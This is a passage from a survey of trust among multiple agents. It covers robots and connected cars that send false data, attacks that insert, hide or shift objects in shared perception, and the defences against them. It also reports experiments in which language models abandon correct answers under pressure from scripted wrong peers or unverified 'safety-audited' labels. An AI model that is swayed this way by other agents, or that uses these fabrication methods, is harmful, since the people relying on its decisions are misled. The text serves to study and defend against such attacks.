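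In *Imprecise Belief Fusion Improves Multi-agent Social Learning*, Liu, Lawry and Crosscombe (2026) studied a gentler way to recover from a bad start, in which agents become less certain when they disagree. In their model, an agent's belief is a list of the situations it considers possible. For example, if each of two locations may or may not contain casualties, there are four situations that an agent could list. When two agents meet and their lists are similar enough, both keep only the situations that appear on both lists. Otherwise, both take on the combined list, which includes every situation on either one. *Precise fusion* uses the combined list only when the two lists have nothing in common, while *imprecise fusion* also uses it when they overlap but aren't similar enough.

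Suppose one agent considers three situations possible and meets a peer that is certain of one of them. Under precise fusion, the agent becomes certain of that situation too. Under moderately imprecise fusion, an overlap of one in three is too small, so both agents end up considering all three possible. The peer can now look for evidence, which agents in this model do only while they are uncertain.

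Liu and colleagues started a population with 97% of its members certain of a completely false belief. Evidence about each location was wrong 40% of the time, and agents had an even chance of receiving evidence and of meeting a peer in each round. With precise fusion, the population settled on the false belief. With moderately imprecise fusion, its members' opinions became varied and uncertain before it settled on the truth. With highly imprecise fusion, it never settled, even when 97% of its members had started with the right belief.

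Imprecision is therefore useful mainly when a population may be wrong and its evidence is noisy. With a 30% error rate, the truth was the only stable outcome for about 30% of the combinations of meeting rate and evidence rate, and moderate imprecision raised that share to about 50%. Imprecision had no benefit when the evidence was perfect. The model has only two propositions, lets any agent meet any other and contains no liars. It also makes certainty unusually harmful, because an agent that is certain stops looking for evidence. A robot whose sensors keep running would have less need for imprecise fusion to make it reconsider.

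### Trust in robots and trust in objects

An overall trust score may not expose a robot that lies only occasionally. *Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives separate trust scores to robots and to the objects they report.

The NeST-Bayes method determines which robots should be able to see each reported object. Two robots that report the same object support each other. If a robot should see an object but doesn't report it, that counts as a contradiction. At every step, a neural network trained on simulated scenarios combines the agreements and contradictions into a score between 0 and 1 for each robot and each object. NeST-Bayes adds this score to a running total of positive evidence and adds 1 minus the score to a total of negative evidence. Both totals start at 1, and trust is the positive total divided by the sum of the two. After ten steps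 with a score of 0.8, for example, trust is 9/12, or 0.75. The threshold for acceptance is 0.5.

The hardest adversaries could make up to five false changes per step, which they chose based on their neighbours' reports. Careful ones added false objects that other robots already seemed to support and hid real objects that few others had reported. Aggressive ones accepted more contradiction to do more damage.

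| | Accepted robots that were honest | Honest robots accepted | Accepted objects that were real | Real objects accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful liars, trust everyone | 85.1% | 100% | 88.3% | 100% |
| Careful liars, NeST-Bayes | 86.5% | 92.5% | 97.0% | 94.4% |
| Aggressive liars, trust everyone | 85.1% | 100% | 86.1% | 100% |
| Aggressive liars, NeST-Bayes | 98.8% | 93.8% | 98.3% | 95.4% |

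These averages imply that NeST-Bayes excluded only about one in six careful liars, compared with more than nine in ten aggressive ones, yet it still removed most of the false objects. An honest robot with a clear view can contradict a report of a false object even if the liar's other reports are accurate, so a team can reject the object without identifying the liar.

Most of this benefit came simply from comparing reports. A rule that counted the same agreements and contradictions, without a neural network, raised the share of accepted objects that were real to 95.5%. MATE, an earlier method with hand-written rules, reached 96.3%. The network helped more when many robots lied. When 40% to 50% did, 93.3% of the objects that NeST-Bayes accepted were real, compared with 86.2% for simple counting.

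NeST-Bayes also wrongly rejected some real objects. In a more realistic simulation of a warehouse with five robots, two of them dishonest, it raised the share of accepted objects that were real from 71% to 97%, but it rejected 15% of the real objects. Some objects in the warehouse were people walking about, and for a robot that has to avoid them, missing a person is much worse than accepting a box that isn't there.

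An object that only one robot can see keeps its starting trust of 0.5, which is just enough for acceptance if that robot is trusted. This allows an honest report from a lone witness, like the robot next to the fire, to be accepted, but it allows a lone robot's false report just as easily.

### Simulated noise and hand-built adversaries

The researchers chose the errors in all these simulations, and usually made them independent. Wang and colleagues, for example, drew each robot's false-alarm and missed-object rates separately from a range of 1% to 5%. Real errors, however, often have a common cause. If a reflection made every honest robot report the same false object, their agreement would count as strong evidence that the object was real.

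One remedy is to take the noise from real robots. *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026) recorded about 34,000 trust values for honest communication links and 69,000 for malicious ones in experiments with physical robots, then sampled from these recordings to simulate larger groups. This gives the errors a realistic size and frequency, but each sample was drawn independently. If a real link gives misleading readings for ten seconds in a row, the simulation scatters those readings over time and between robots, which makes them much easier to average out.

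Researchers also chose how the adversaries behaved, and small changes in that behavior made a large difference, as with the filter that Zakir and colleagues tested. Their own detection rule looked for near-identical reports, which suited the liars they had programmed. They repeated one experiment with eight physical robots, and the numbers of robots changed in much the same way as in simulation. However, they ran each configuration only once, and the physical liars followed the same scripts as the simulated ones.

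Success against a scripted adversary is therefore weak evidence that a defence would stop an attacker who studies it. Wang and colleagues trained their network partly on aggressive liars, and it detected them much better than careful liars, which were absent from its training. Even the careful liars tried only to avoid contradiction by their neighbours and ignored the trust scores. An attacker who understood the scoring could report honestly on areas that others could see and place false objects where only it could see.

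## Security tests on vehicles that share perception

In most robot simulations, the robots that send false data follow simple scripts. Security researchers instead search for the false data that does the most damage, then test which defences detect it. Much of this work concerns cars, because a car that accepts false data may brake for no reason or hit something it should have detected.

Better detection is a good reason for cars to share perception despite that risk. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the improvement using *average precision*, a score out of 100 that is high only if a detector finds most real objects and reports few false ones. The score was 56 for a car using only its own sensors and 81 when five cars shared neural features.

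Most of these tests use lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points.

### How one false contribution enters the fused view

The attacker usually controls one car in the group. That car has valid credentials and signs its messages correctly, so checking signatures does not stop the attack. The attacker can change anything that car sends but cannot alter messages from other cars.

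How much an attacker can achieve depends on the stage at which the cars combine their data. In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) tried to insert a nonexistent vehicle into a victim's view, or hide a real one, at a chosen spot within 30 metres. They tested each goal in 300 simulated scenes, each with three to five connected cars.

| What the cars share | Inserted a false vehicle | Hid a real vehicle |
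|---|---|---|
| Raw lidar points (early fusion) | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Neural features (intermediate fusion) | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Detected objects (late fusion) | 98.7% | 0.3% |

In late fusion, the attacker adds a fake object to its list, and the receiver has no evidence to check that object against. Leaving a real object off the list has almost no effect, because the object stays in the fused view as long as one honest car reports it.

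In early and intermediate fusion, the receiver runs a detector on the merged data. False points or features can make an empty spot look like a vehicle. They can also distort the merged data around a real vehicle so that the detector misses it, even when honest cars have sent good data about it. Sharing richer data therefore lets a dishonest car erase real objects, which late fusion largely prevents.

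These success rates don't measure how precisely an attacker can place an object, because Zhang and colleagues counted an insertion as successful if a detected object overlapped the chosen spot at all. The attacks still worked at least 60% of the time when the network lost a tenth of all messages. Adding a second attacker raised the success rate by only 2% to 5%. Pedestrians were easier to hide than vehicles because fewer laser points hit them.

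### From spoiled detections to a reported collision

The first tests of this kind had the cruder aim of causing as many detection errors as possible. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, did this by making small changes to one car's features. Average precision fell from 82 to 8 with two cars, but only from 93 to 76 with six, because the unaltered messages diluted the altered one. Random changes of the same size had no effect, so a defence that only limits the size of changes would not help much.

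Tu and colleagues also tested two remedies. One was a form of robust averaging that combined the cars' features with a median instead of a mean. With six cars, this raised average precision under attack from 76 to 86 but lowered it from 93 to 91 when there was no attack. With two cars, average precision under attack was only 13, because a median needs a majority of honest values.

The other remedy was to train the network on attacked messages. With two cars, this raised average precision to 83, slightly above its level before the attack. However, the training is less effective when the attack differs from the one used in training. In a group of four, a network trained against one attacker scored 90 against one attacker but 75 against three.

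Zhang and colleagues objected that this attack was unrealistic. The attacker needed the other cars' data from the same instant, which would arrive too late to use. The attack also produced an average of 56 false objects per frame, many of them off the road, so it would be easy to notice. Their own attacks needed no such data and changed little outside the chosen spot.

They then recorded eight scenarios with three lidar-equipped cars at MCity, a test site at the University of Michigan. They applied the attacks to the recordings and gave the results to Apollo, Baidu's driving software. In one scenario, the victim car was turning right at a green light. A false vehicle appeared in 76% of the frames over five seconds, and Apollo stopped the car to let it pass.

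In another scenario, a parked car was about to join a road and should have given way to a vehicle approaching from behind. The attack hid that vehicle for 45 frames and failed in the last five, but by then it was too late, and Apollo reported a collision. The sensor data in these tests came from real cars, but the collision happened only in software. Eight staged scenarios also can't show how often an attack would cause harm in ordinary traffic.

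### Cars that exchange sentences

Cars could also describe the traffic to each other in words. *SafeCoop* tested this in the CARLA driving simulator with 32 dangerous scenarios and four connected cars, each controlled by a language model that can interpret images. The cars exchanged descriptions of the scene, the objects in it and their own intentions. The table gives their driving score, which rewards progress along the route and penalises collisions.

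| Condition | Score without defence | Score with defence |
|---|---|---|
| Cars share messages, no attack | 55.9 | – |
| Each car drives alone | 34.7 | – |
| Attacker blocks messages | 39.6 | – |
| Attacker delays or repeats messages | 42.3 | 46.3 |
| Attacker falsifies content | 30.3 | 51.3 |
| Attacker falsifies content and invents extra cars | 35.1 | 52.6 |

False content was the only attack that left the cars worse off than if they had ignored each other. Most of the harm was lost progress. Cars that received false content completed 43% of their routes, compared with 56% when driving alone, but they had fewer collisions of every kind.

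The defence uses language models to check each message in three ways. One model checks for harmful or malicious content. Another converts phrases such as "on the left" to the receiver's viewpoint and compares the description with what the receiver's cameras show. A third compares the message with those from other cars and with the sender's own previous message. Each check produces a suspicion score, and the receiver ignores the sender if the average of the three is too high.

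Stale messages were the hardest to detect. The defence's F1 score, which is high only if the defence catches most attackers and raises few false alarms, was 62% for false content but 33% for delayed or repeated messages. A stale message is often plausible. The time stamps and expiry times discussed earlier are a simpler remedy, provided an attacker can't falsify them.

The checks took about a second with GPT-4.1, while *SafeCoop* puts the limit for real-time driving at half a second or less. Results also depended heavily on the model. F1 against false content combined with invented cars ranged from 7% with GPT-4.1-nano to 75% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models may well be faster and more accurate.

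### Defences that look for disagreement

Most defences for cars that share sensor data, features or object lists assume that false data will conflict with honest data. They differ in what they compare and how they respond to a conflict.

*ROBOSAC* compares whole scenes. The receiver picks a random group of peers, fuses their data with its own, and compares the resulting list of objects with the list from its own sensors alone. It accepts the group if the two lists are similar enough and otherwise tries another. It measures similarity as the number of objects on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them.

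Suppose the receiver sees 15 objects and an honest group adds 5 that it could not see. The similarity is 15/20, or 0.75. If a member of the group also inserts a false vehicle, the similarity falls to 15/21, or 0.71. A threshold between these values would reject the group with the false vehicle, but it would also reject an honest group that found 7 extra objects, whose similarity is 0.68. The threshold has to be low because real objects that the receiver could not see reduce the similarity as much as false ones do.

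*MADE* uses statistical tests to decide whether a peer's disagreement is unusual. It measures how far the peer's objects and features differ from the receiver's own view, then compares the result with calibration data from honest peers. If only 1% of honest peers disagreed as much, the disagreement is probably suspicious. A designer can therefore choose the false alarm rate in advance, as long as honest peers on the road behave like those in the calibration data.

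*LUCIA* reduces a peer's influence without excluding the peer. Many networks for intermediate fusion use *attention*, which sets how much weight each peer's features get. LUCIA lowers the weight for peers whose features differ from the rest, so it acts as a gate on features, similar to the learned gates on hidden states in language models.

In *CAD*, which Zhang and colleagues developed along with their attacks, every car sends a small map that marks areas of the road as free, occupied or unknown. The receiver merges the maps, trusting its own where they conflict, and checks the detected objects against the result. A detected vehicle in a free area suggests an insertion, and an occupied area without a detected vehicle suggests a removal.

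CAD detected between 81% and 84% of each type of targeted attack in the simulated scenes, though the paper's abstract gives 91.5%. In the merging scenario at MCity, it raised an alarm 2.1 seconds before the potential collision. The method works only if at least one honest car can see the targeted area. This was almost always the case in the simulated scenes, where honest cars' maps covered 99.9% of the area within 10 metres of the victim and 95.6% within 30 metres. The maps would overlap much less on an emptier road.

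*MATE*, compared earlier with NeST-Bayes, follows reports over time. It keeps a trust score for each *track*, which is an object followed from frame to frame, and a single score for each peer that covers its reports on all objects. A peer gains trust by reporting objects that the fused view also contains, and loses trust by failing to report an object that should be in its view.

### When no vehicle is trusted

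ROBOSAC, MADE and CAD all rely on the receiver's own data. Yu and colleagues argue that this is unsafe because an attacker could interfere with the receiver's lidar from outside. Their method, *pseudo-random Bayesian inference*, assumes that any car's data, including the receiver's, could be false, and checks it against the recent past.

Traffic changes little between consecutive frames. ROBOSAC's measure of similarity between them was about 0.8 without an attack and rarely above 0.3 during one. When the similarity drops sharply, the method divides the cars into two groups, fuses each group's data separately, and checks whether either result resembles the last frame it accepted. It counts how often each car belongs to a group that passes. Any group that includes a car sending false data fails, so that car's count stays at zero.

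The pass rate also indicates how many cars are lying. When the cars are split randomly into two groups, each liar has an even chance of being in either one, so a group contains none of the k liars with probability 1/2^k. If a quarter of the groups pass, there are probably two liars. In that case, the method puts the two most suspicious cars in one group and the rest in the other, and the second group should pass.

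With two attackers among five cars, average precision fell from 81 to 17. The defence restored it to 69, well above the 56 of a car driving alone. The defence identified every attacker, even when four of the five cars were attackers, but in one of the four settings it wrongly flagged 6% of honest cars. It needed 2.5 extra checks per frame on average, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC.

These results depend on attacks that spoil the whole scene. An attacker that hid one vehicle out of twenty would barely change the similarity between frames, so the method would probably not react. It would then accept the false frame as its reference, and the next false frame would look normal. The method also assumes the first frame is correct, and it becomes slow in larger groups. With five cars, it needed two to four frames on average to identify the attackers, but with fifteen it needed about 100, and with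 twenty up to 500, which is 50 seconds at ten frames per second.

### One lie among a hundred true reports

An attacker who lies about one object is hard to catch with a single trust score for the whole car. Suppose a car reports 100 objects correctly and misreports one other object in every frame for 20 frames. As in NeST-Bayes, its score is the positive evidence divided by all the evidence, with positive and negative evidence each starting at 1. The car's score is 2,001 / 2,022, or about 0.99. A separate score for the misreported object would be 1/22, or about 0.05.

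Waiting longer doesn't help, because true and false reports accumulate at the same relative rate. After 200 frames, the pooled score is still 0.99.

Stricter penalties don't solve the problem either. Suppose an honest car with a slightly worse sensor makes three brief errors per frame, about different objects each time. Its pooled score after 20 frames is 0.97, already lower than the liar's. If every error counted ten times, the liar would score 0.91 and the honest car 0.76. The liar's errors differ in that they all concern the same object, but a pooled score discards this information.

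Liu and colleagues call this problem *cross-object evidence dilution* and designed SABER to avoid it. Keeping a full score for every object would cause many false alarms, because a car that reports 100 objects has 100 chances to look bad by accident. SABER therefore screens the reports first and examines only the persistent conflicts:

1. It uses MATE's method to give each car an overall trust score.
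2. For each car and each nearby object, it keeps a running total of conflicts. The total rises when the car fails to report an object it should see, or reports one that matches no accepted object. It falls when the conflict is absent, but never below zero.
3. If the total passes a threshold, SABER compares the car's reports on that object with the other cars' reports.
4. It keeps a separate trust score for the car's reports on that object, and the lowest of these scores sets a limit on the car's overall trust.

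The running total in step 2 is a standard statistical tool called CUSUM. Suppose honest cars miss a nearby object in 5% of frames, and SABER looks for cars that miss it in 50%. Each miss adds ln(0.50/0.05), or 2.3, and each correct report subtracts ln(0.95/0.50), or 0.64. With a threshold of 8, four misses in a row trigger a closer examination, while the effect of a single miss disappears after four correct reports. (These numbers are invented. The designers set the real threshold so that it is rarely crossed when nobody is lying.)

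In step 3, SABER uses the other cars' reports to estimate the probability q that the object exists. The examined car's consistency with the others is q if it reports the object and 1 − q if it doesn't. SABER weights this evidence in proportion to |2q − 1|, so it has no weight when the other cars' evidence is evenly balanced (q = 0.5). SABER excludes the examined car's own reports from q so that a lying car can't support its own claim.

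Suppose the other cars' reports imply a 90% chance that the object is there, and the examined car keeps omitting it. The examined car's consistency is then 0.1. With one plausible choice of settings, its trust score for that object falls from 0.80 to 0.26 after one such frame, 0.14 after three, and just below 0.10 after six. SABER flags the car when the score reaches 0.10. Conflicts from the screening also count once the examination begins. Old evidence gradually fades, so a car can recover.

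### How well SABER detects liars

Liu and colleagues tested SABER on 688 attack cases from OPV2V, a collection of simulated traffic scenes. Each case had three to five cars and one attacker, with ten honest frames followed by ten attacked ones. The table covers attacks in which the attacker lied about one object. The figure before each slash is the share of attackers that the defence flagged, and the figure after it is the share of honest cars it flagged.

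| Attack | SABER | MATE | LUCIA | ROBOSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide an object, late fusion | 90% / 3% | 97% / 15% | – | – |
| Insert an object, late fusion | 100% / 6% | 11% / 10% | – | – |
| Hide an object, intermediate fusion | 86% / 1% | 95% / 26% | 30% / 28% | 4% / 4% |
| Insert an object, intermediate fusion | 88% / 1% | 34% / 21% | 27% / 27% | 2% / 2% |

The intermediate-fusion attacks in the table come from Zhang and colleagues. Against these attacks, LUCIA and ROBOSAC flagged attackers about as often as honest cars, so their flags did not help identify the attacker. LUCIA did much better against SOMBRA, an attack that changes features across the whole scene. LUCIA flagged 91% of those attackers and 3% of honest cars, compared with 86% and 2% for SABER.

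MATE caught slightly more of the cars that hid objects, but it also flagged many more honest ones. It was weak against false objects because a new track has no history, and the attacker's own reports help establish it. Quadrupling MATE's penalty for conflicts raised its detection of false objects in late fusion from 11% to 36%, but it then flagged 32% of honest cars.

The choice of threshold can make such comparisons misleading, so Liu and colleagues also measured how well each score separates attackers from honest cars across all thresholds. They calculated the probability that a random attacker has a lower trust score than a random honest car, where 0.5 is no better than chance. For inserted objects in late fusion, this probability was 0.96 for SABER and 0.53 for MATE, so SABER's advantage is not simply due to a better choice of threshold.

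SABER is weak against short lies. In late fusion, it caught every attacker that inserted an object for ten frames, but 27% of those that did so for seven frames and 1% for five. The five-frame attackers already had lower trust scores than most honest cars, but not low enough to be flagged. Five frames last about half a second, which limits the harm. An attacker could also switch between objects, which would spread the conflicts over several scores.

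The test cases also favoured SABER because every false object was in a place that at least two honest cars could see. If only one honest car can see the place, SABER may not be able to tell whether that car or the one reporting the object is lying. If no honest car can see it, SABER has nothing to compare the report with.

### An honest car that looks like a liar

These defences assume that the car that disagrees with the others is at fault. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the group that developed SABER, describes an attack called *TrustFlip* that exploits this assumption without sending any false messages. It uses a physical object that detectors recognise as a vehicle from the side but often miss from behind. An honest car following the object omits it from its report, while honest cars at other angles include it.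 The defence then treats the car behind the object as a liar.

The tests placed the object in simulated scenes from OPV2V and in real recordings from the V2X-Real dataset. The table shows how often each defence penalised the honest car when faced with the version of the object that worked best against that defence, and how often it did so with an ordinary vehicle in the same place.

| Defence and data | Ordinary vehicle | TrustFlip object | TrustFlip object, with TrustReflect |
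|---|---|---|---|
| MATE, simulated | 13% | 88% | 29% |
| MATE, real recordings | 28% | 55% | 25% |
| MADE, simulated | 10% | 52% | 9% |
| CAD, simulated | – | 51% | 1% |
| LUCIA, simulated | 37% | 57% | 10% |

The highest figure, 87.76%, is for MATE with one detector. With another detector, the figure was 43%, compared with 20% for an ordinary vehicle. The attack lowered average precision by up to 6 points. In ordinary scenes without the object, excluding the honest car from every frame lowered it by 5 to 11 points, depending on the system, so the attack can't do much more damage than that on average. Individual cases may be worse, such as when only the excluded car can see a pedestrian.

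MATE catches 97% of attackers that hide an object in late fusion because it penalises a car that repeatedly omits something the others report. It penalises an honest car behind the TrustFlip object for the same reason. ROBOSAC rarely excluded the honest car because a disagreement about one object hardly affects its comparison, but this also makes it miss nearly all liars who target one object. A defence that reacts strongly to a small disagreement will also penalise honest disagreement, which Liu and colleagues call the *sensitivity–attribution dilemma*.

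This is the honest outlier from fault tolerance theory, except that an attacker can now choose which car is the outlier. The TrustFlip tests did not include SABER, but SABER's design suggests that it would be vulnerable too. It looks for a car that repeatedly omits a nearby object and is contradicted by several other cars, and the honest car in this attack fits that pattern.

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy called *TrustReflect*, in which each car applies the defence's checks to its own data and marks as uncertain any area where they reveal a conflict. The other cars then leave those areas out when they calculate that car's trust score. This reduced the attack's success rate by 35% to 100%. It also reduced the share of honest cars that the defences penalised in ordinary scenes, for example from 37% to 11% for LUCIA.

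This mark plays the same role as "don't know" in Dempster–Shafer theory. Without it, a car that can't make out an object appears to report a clear road. A dishonest car could misuse the marks to avoid a penalty, but it couldn't use them to insert a false object, because the receiver ignores its data for the marked areas. It could still withhold information about those areas.

These defences tend to combine the decision to slow down for a disputed object with the decision to exclude the car that disagrees, and it would also help to separate them. A receiver can slow down without knowing which car is wrong. Excluding a car discards its data on everything else, so it should require much stronger evidence than one disputed object.

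The physical evidence for TrustFlip is limited. Liu and colleagues built two full-size prototypes by hand and scanned them on a closed road with every vehicle stationary. As intended, the detector missed both prototypes from behind and recognised both from the side. They have not shown that the attack works in moving traffic, where the victim would have to stay within a narrow range of angles behind the object.

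### Scenes and attacks outside the tests

Most of these tests involved three to five connected cars and simulated scenes. Performance can be much worse on real data. Even without the TrustFlip object, MATE penalised the honest car about twice as often in real recordings as in simulation, partly because noisy detections made it harder to track objects from frame to frame.

OPV2V originally contained only vehicles, so most of these results don't cover pedestrians or cyclists. When Zhang and colleagues added both to the simulation, CAD's false alarm rate rose by about 12 percentage points for pedestrians and 4 for cyclists. CAD evaluates a conflict by its area, and a small map error can cover as much area as a person.

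The studies are also not fully independent. Qingzhao Zhang is an author of the 2023 attacks, SABER and TrustFlip, and two of SABER's other authors helped to develop LUCIA. This overlap has advantages, since the same people have attacked and defended similar systems, but it also means that many of the comparisons rely on the same dataset and kinds of attack.

Defences that work well against older attacks can fail against a new kind. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes an attack that shifts the apparent position of a real vehicle by up to half a metre per frame, instead of inserting or hiding objects. The vehicle seems to be moving into the victim's lane, or out of it when it is really approaching. In a driving simulator, the false approach caused unnecessary braking in 75% of scenarios, and the false departure raised the risk of a collision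 in 40%.

Existing defences, including CAD, MATE, ROBOSAC, LUCIA and MADE, detected fewer than 13% of these attacks. The shifted vehicle still overlaps its true position, so comparing objects or maps reveals little conflict. The attack also changes only about 50 of the 140,000 locations in a feature map, too few to affect an average over the whole map. This is the same dilution problem described earlier, but with locations instead of objects.

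Zhang and colleagues responded with a defence that examines the features around each object that matters for the car's next move. It detected between 58% and 84% of the attacks, with a 5% false alarm rate. But it does this by reacting to smaller disagreements about nearby objects, so it may also be easier to turn against an honest car with an unusual view.

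## Experiments on language models facing wrong peers

A vehicle that doubts a peer's report can check it against its own lidar data or the previous frame, but a language model often has only the question, its own reasoning and its peers' answers. Researchers have tested how well models weigh this information without a trust score or a gate.

Most of the experiments adapt a 1951 study by the psychologist Solomon Asch on *conformity*, which means giving up one's own answer for the one that peers agree on. One real participant sat among seven to nine actors, and everyone in turn said which of three lines matched a fourth. On some trials, all the actors gave the same wrong answer before the participant spoke. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) report in *LLMs Trust Their Own* that participants went along with the actors on about 32% of these trials, even though the right answer was easy to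 see. When one actor gave the right answer, the figure fell to about 5.5%.

In the version for language models, the model answers a question alone, then is given its peers' answers and answers again. The peers are usually scripted, so researchers can set how many there are, what they answer and how the prompt describes them. A scripted answer looks the same in the prompt as a live one. But scripted peers don't respond to the model or influence each other, so these experiments capture only one step of a discussion.

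### Harmful and beneficial revision

Harmful revisions change right answers to wrong ones, and beneficial revisions do the reverse. Researchers need the rates of both to tell good judgement from stubbornness.

Qu and colleagues measured both rates in four small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They used 2,500 multiple-choice questions and six peers that gave answers without reasons.

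| Model | Right answers abandoned when all peers were wrong | Wrong answers corrected when all peers were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18.4% | 5.0% |
| All four | 62.9% | 51.5% |

Gemma had by far the lowest rate of harmful revision of the four models, but it also failed to correct 95% of its mistakes. Qwen followed its peers almost every time, whether they were right or wrong. The comparison is a little unfair because the models had already failed the questions in the last column, which are probably harder. Even so, the table shows little sign that any of the models could tell good peers from bad ones.

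Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. Compared with a mixed group of peers, a unanimously wrong group raised harmful revision by 47 percentage points, while a unanimously right group raised beneficial revision by only 19. But the mixed group already favored the right answer, since three of its six members gave it and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Replacing this group with six correct peers is therefore a smaller change than replacing it with six wrong ones. The revision rates with unanimous peers are much closer together, at 62.9% for harmful revision and 51.5% for beneficial revision, and differences in question difficulty may explain some of the remaining gap.

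Wrong peers also make models' existing mistakes more uniform. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models switched to it in 56.8% of cases where they had started with a different wrong answer. A vote count would then show wide agreement with no new evidence behind it. Similarly, Hussain and Nielbo found that when models abandoned right answers, they mostly moved to the option the group had named instead of scattering over the others.

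Models sometimes revise their answers even when their peers offer none. When all six peers said only that they were unsure, the models still changed 25% of their answers, and Llama and Mistral changed about 44%. Perhaps a model treats a repeated question as a sign that its first answer was wrong. A study without this control will count some of these changes as conformity.

Titles such as "team leader" also had an effect, but its size is uncertain. As the number of peers with titles rose from one to five out of six, models switched to those peers' answer more often, by about 30 percentage points when it was right and 28 when it was wrong. Much of this increase may come from more peers backing that answer, since the peers without titles always backed a different one. Giving a title to one member of the mixed group raised harmful revision by only five points, from 15.6% to 20.6%.

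Asking the models to reason step by step lowered harmful revision from 64% to 37% when their peers were unanimously wrong, but it also made the models less willing to accept corrections. Asking them to reflect on their answer afterwards lowered harmful revision to 41%, but it also lowered beneficial revision from 53% to 33% when their peers were unanimously right.

### BenchForm and KAIROS

BenchForm, by Weng, Chen and Wang, is one of two benchmarks from 2025 that shaped this work. It tests models on reasoning problems, separately with right and wrong peers. In some versions, the model first sees earlier rounds that give it a reason to trust or doubt the group. Soffer and colleagues cite its finding that a measure of independence rose from 19.6% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model to 57.6% for the 72-billion-parameter one.

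KAIROS, by Song and colleagues, is set up like a quiz in which the model has already played rounds with the same peers, so it can learn which of them are reliable. Researchers have since trained models to use peers' track records. The prompts in most conformity experiments don't include information about how accurate the peers have been, which makes it hard to say how far a sensible model should follow them.

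### Seven wrong peers

Soffer and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The nine tasks included a text version of Asch's line-comparison test, science questions and logic puzzles. Each model first answered alone, and the researchers kept only the questions it got right. In a new prompt, they then showed it each of these questions with answers from seven peers, who all chose the same wrong letter. The conformity rate is the share of these questions on which the model chose that letter.

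In some conditions, the prompt also assigned the model and its peers to groups based on arbitrary colours ("Group Blue" and "Group Green"), on being AI or human, or on model family. Abrams and colleagues ran a similar study with people in 1990. The table compares the human results with the averages for the 12 models.

| Wrong majority | People | Models answering at once | Models reasoning first |
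|---|---|---|---|
| No group labels | 32% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| From own group | 58% | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| From another group | 8% | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| No labels, one correct ally | 5.5% | 14.1% | 6.0% |
| From own group, one correct ally from another group | – | 21.4% | 8.0% |

The average of 13.3% depends heavily on Llama-3.2-3B, which conformed on 40.8% of questions. No other model exceeded 16.9%, and the remaining eleven averaged about 10.8%. The increase for a model's own group is small and has modest statistical support, given how many comparisons the researchers made. The decrease for other groups has stronger support. Surprisingly, the meaningless colours produced the largest decrease, lowering conformity to 4.2%. A majority labelled as human had about the same influence as an unlabelled one.

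A single ally had much less effect on models than on people. For the four models with at least 27 billion parameters, one ally lowered conformity only from 7.1% to 6.0%, although five lowered it to 0.2%. For models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, one ally raised conformity from 10.4% to 13.5%, and it fell sharply only as the correct peers approached a majority.

An ally from another group made the models more likely to follow a wrong majority. When a human gave the right answer against a wrong AI majority, the models followed the majority 20.0% of the time, compared with 17.4% when nobody dissented. This could matter if an AI agent has to decide whose comments to act on when a human reviewer objects to a software change that several AI reviewers have already approved.

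Claims about safety had a larger effect than group labels. Conformity reached 35.8% when the prompt described the model and the wrong majority as safety-audited or safety-aligned and the one correct peer as lacking that status. The label was a single unverified sentence, and even a real safety audit would be weak evidence of a peer's knowledge of physics.

An important limit of the experiment is that the peers were always wrong. A model that dismissed everything from Group Green would get a perfect score, so the fall to 4.2% looks like good judgement in this test, but the same behaviour would be prejudice if Group Green were right.

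The other limit is that some of the answers the models "gave up" were probably guesses, and it is reasonable to abandon a guess when seven peers disagree with it. On the line task, which had three options, the models with up to 4 billion parameters were right only 48% of the time when alone. If a model either knows the answer or picks at random, more than half of those right answers were lucky guesses.

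Conformity rates also differ widely between studies of the same model. Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5% of its right answers in Qu and colleagues' experiment, but it conformed at most 16.9% of the time in the experiment by Soffer and colleagues. The tasks differ, and Qu and colleagues count a switch to any wrong answer. The set-up of the conversation probably matters more. Qu and colleagues left the model's first answer in the conversation and then asked it to reconsider, whereas Soffer and colleagues showed it the question and the peers' answers as if for the first time. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from a single conformity rate without a description of the conversation that produced it.

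### Peers that argue their case

Real peers usually give reasons. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied a *representative agent*, which reads the opinions of five peers and makes the final decision for a user. Some peers tried to answer correctly, while the others were told to argue for a particular wrong answer.

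The table shows the representative's accuracy on questions about race and ethnicity from BBQ, a test of social bias. Each question includes a short passage that states the facts needed to answer it. All the agents used the same model, except that o4-mini, a reasoning model, faced wrong peers running on GPT-4o.

| Representative | No wrong peers | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 99.5% | 98.8% | 88.4% | 71.7% |
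| GPT-4o | 99.2% | 97.5% | 79.2% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.6% | 97.8% | 90.8% | 54.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92.2% | 89.0% | 78.1% | 51.8% |
| Gemma3 12B | 99.2% | 95.8% | 76.7% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 94.2% | 73.4% | 48.4% | 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90.7% | 83.3% | 76.2% | 57.0% |

Most of the models lost little accuracy with two wrong peers but a lot once three of the five were wrong. Better models were not always more robust. Qwen2.5 14B was more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B when no peers were wrong, but much less accurate when two or more were.

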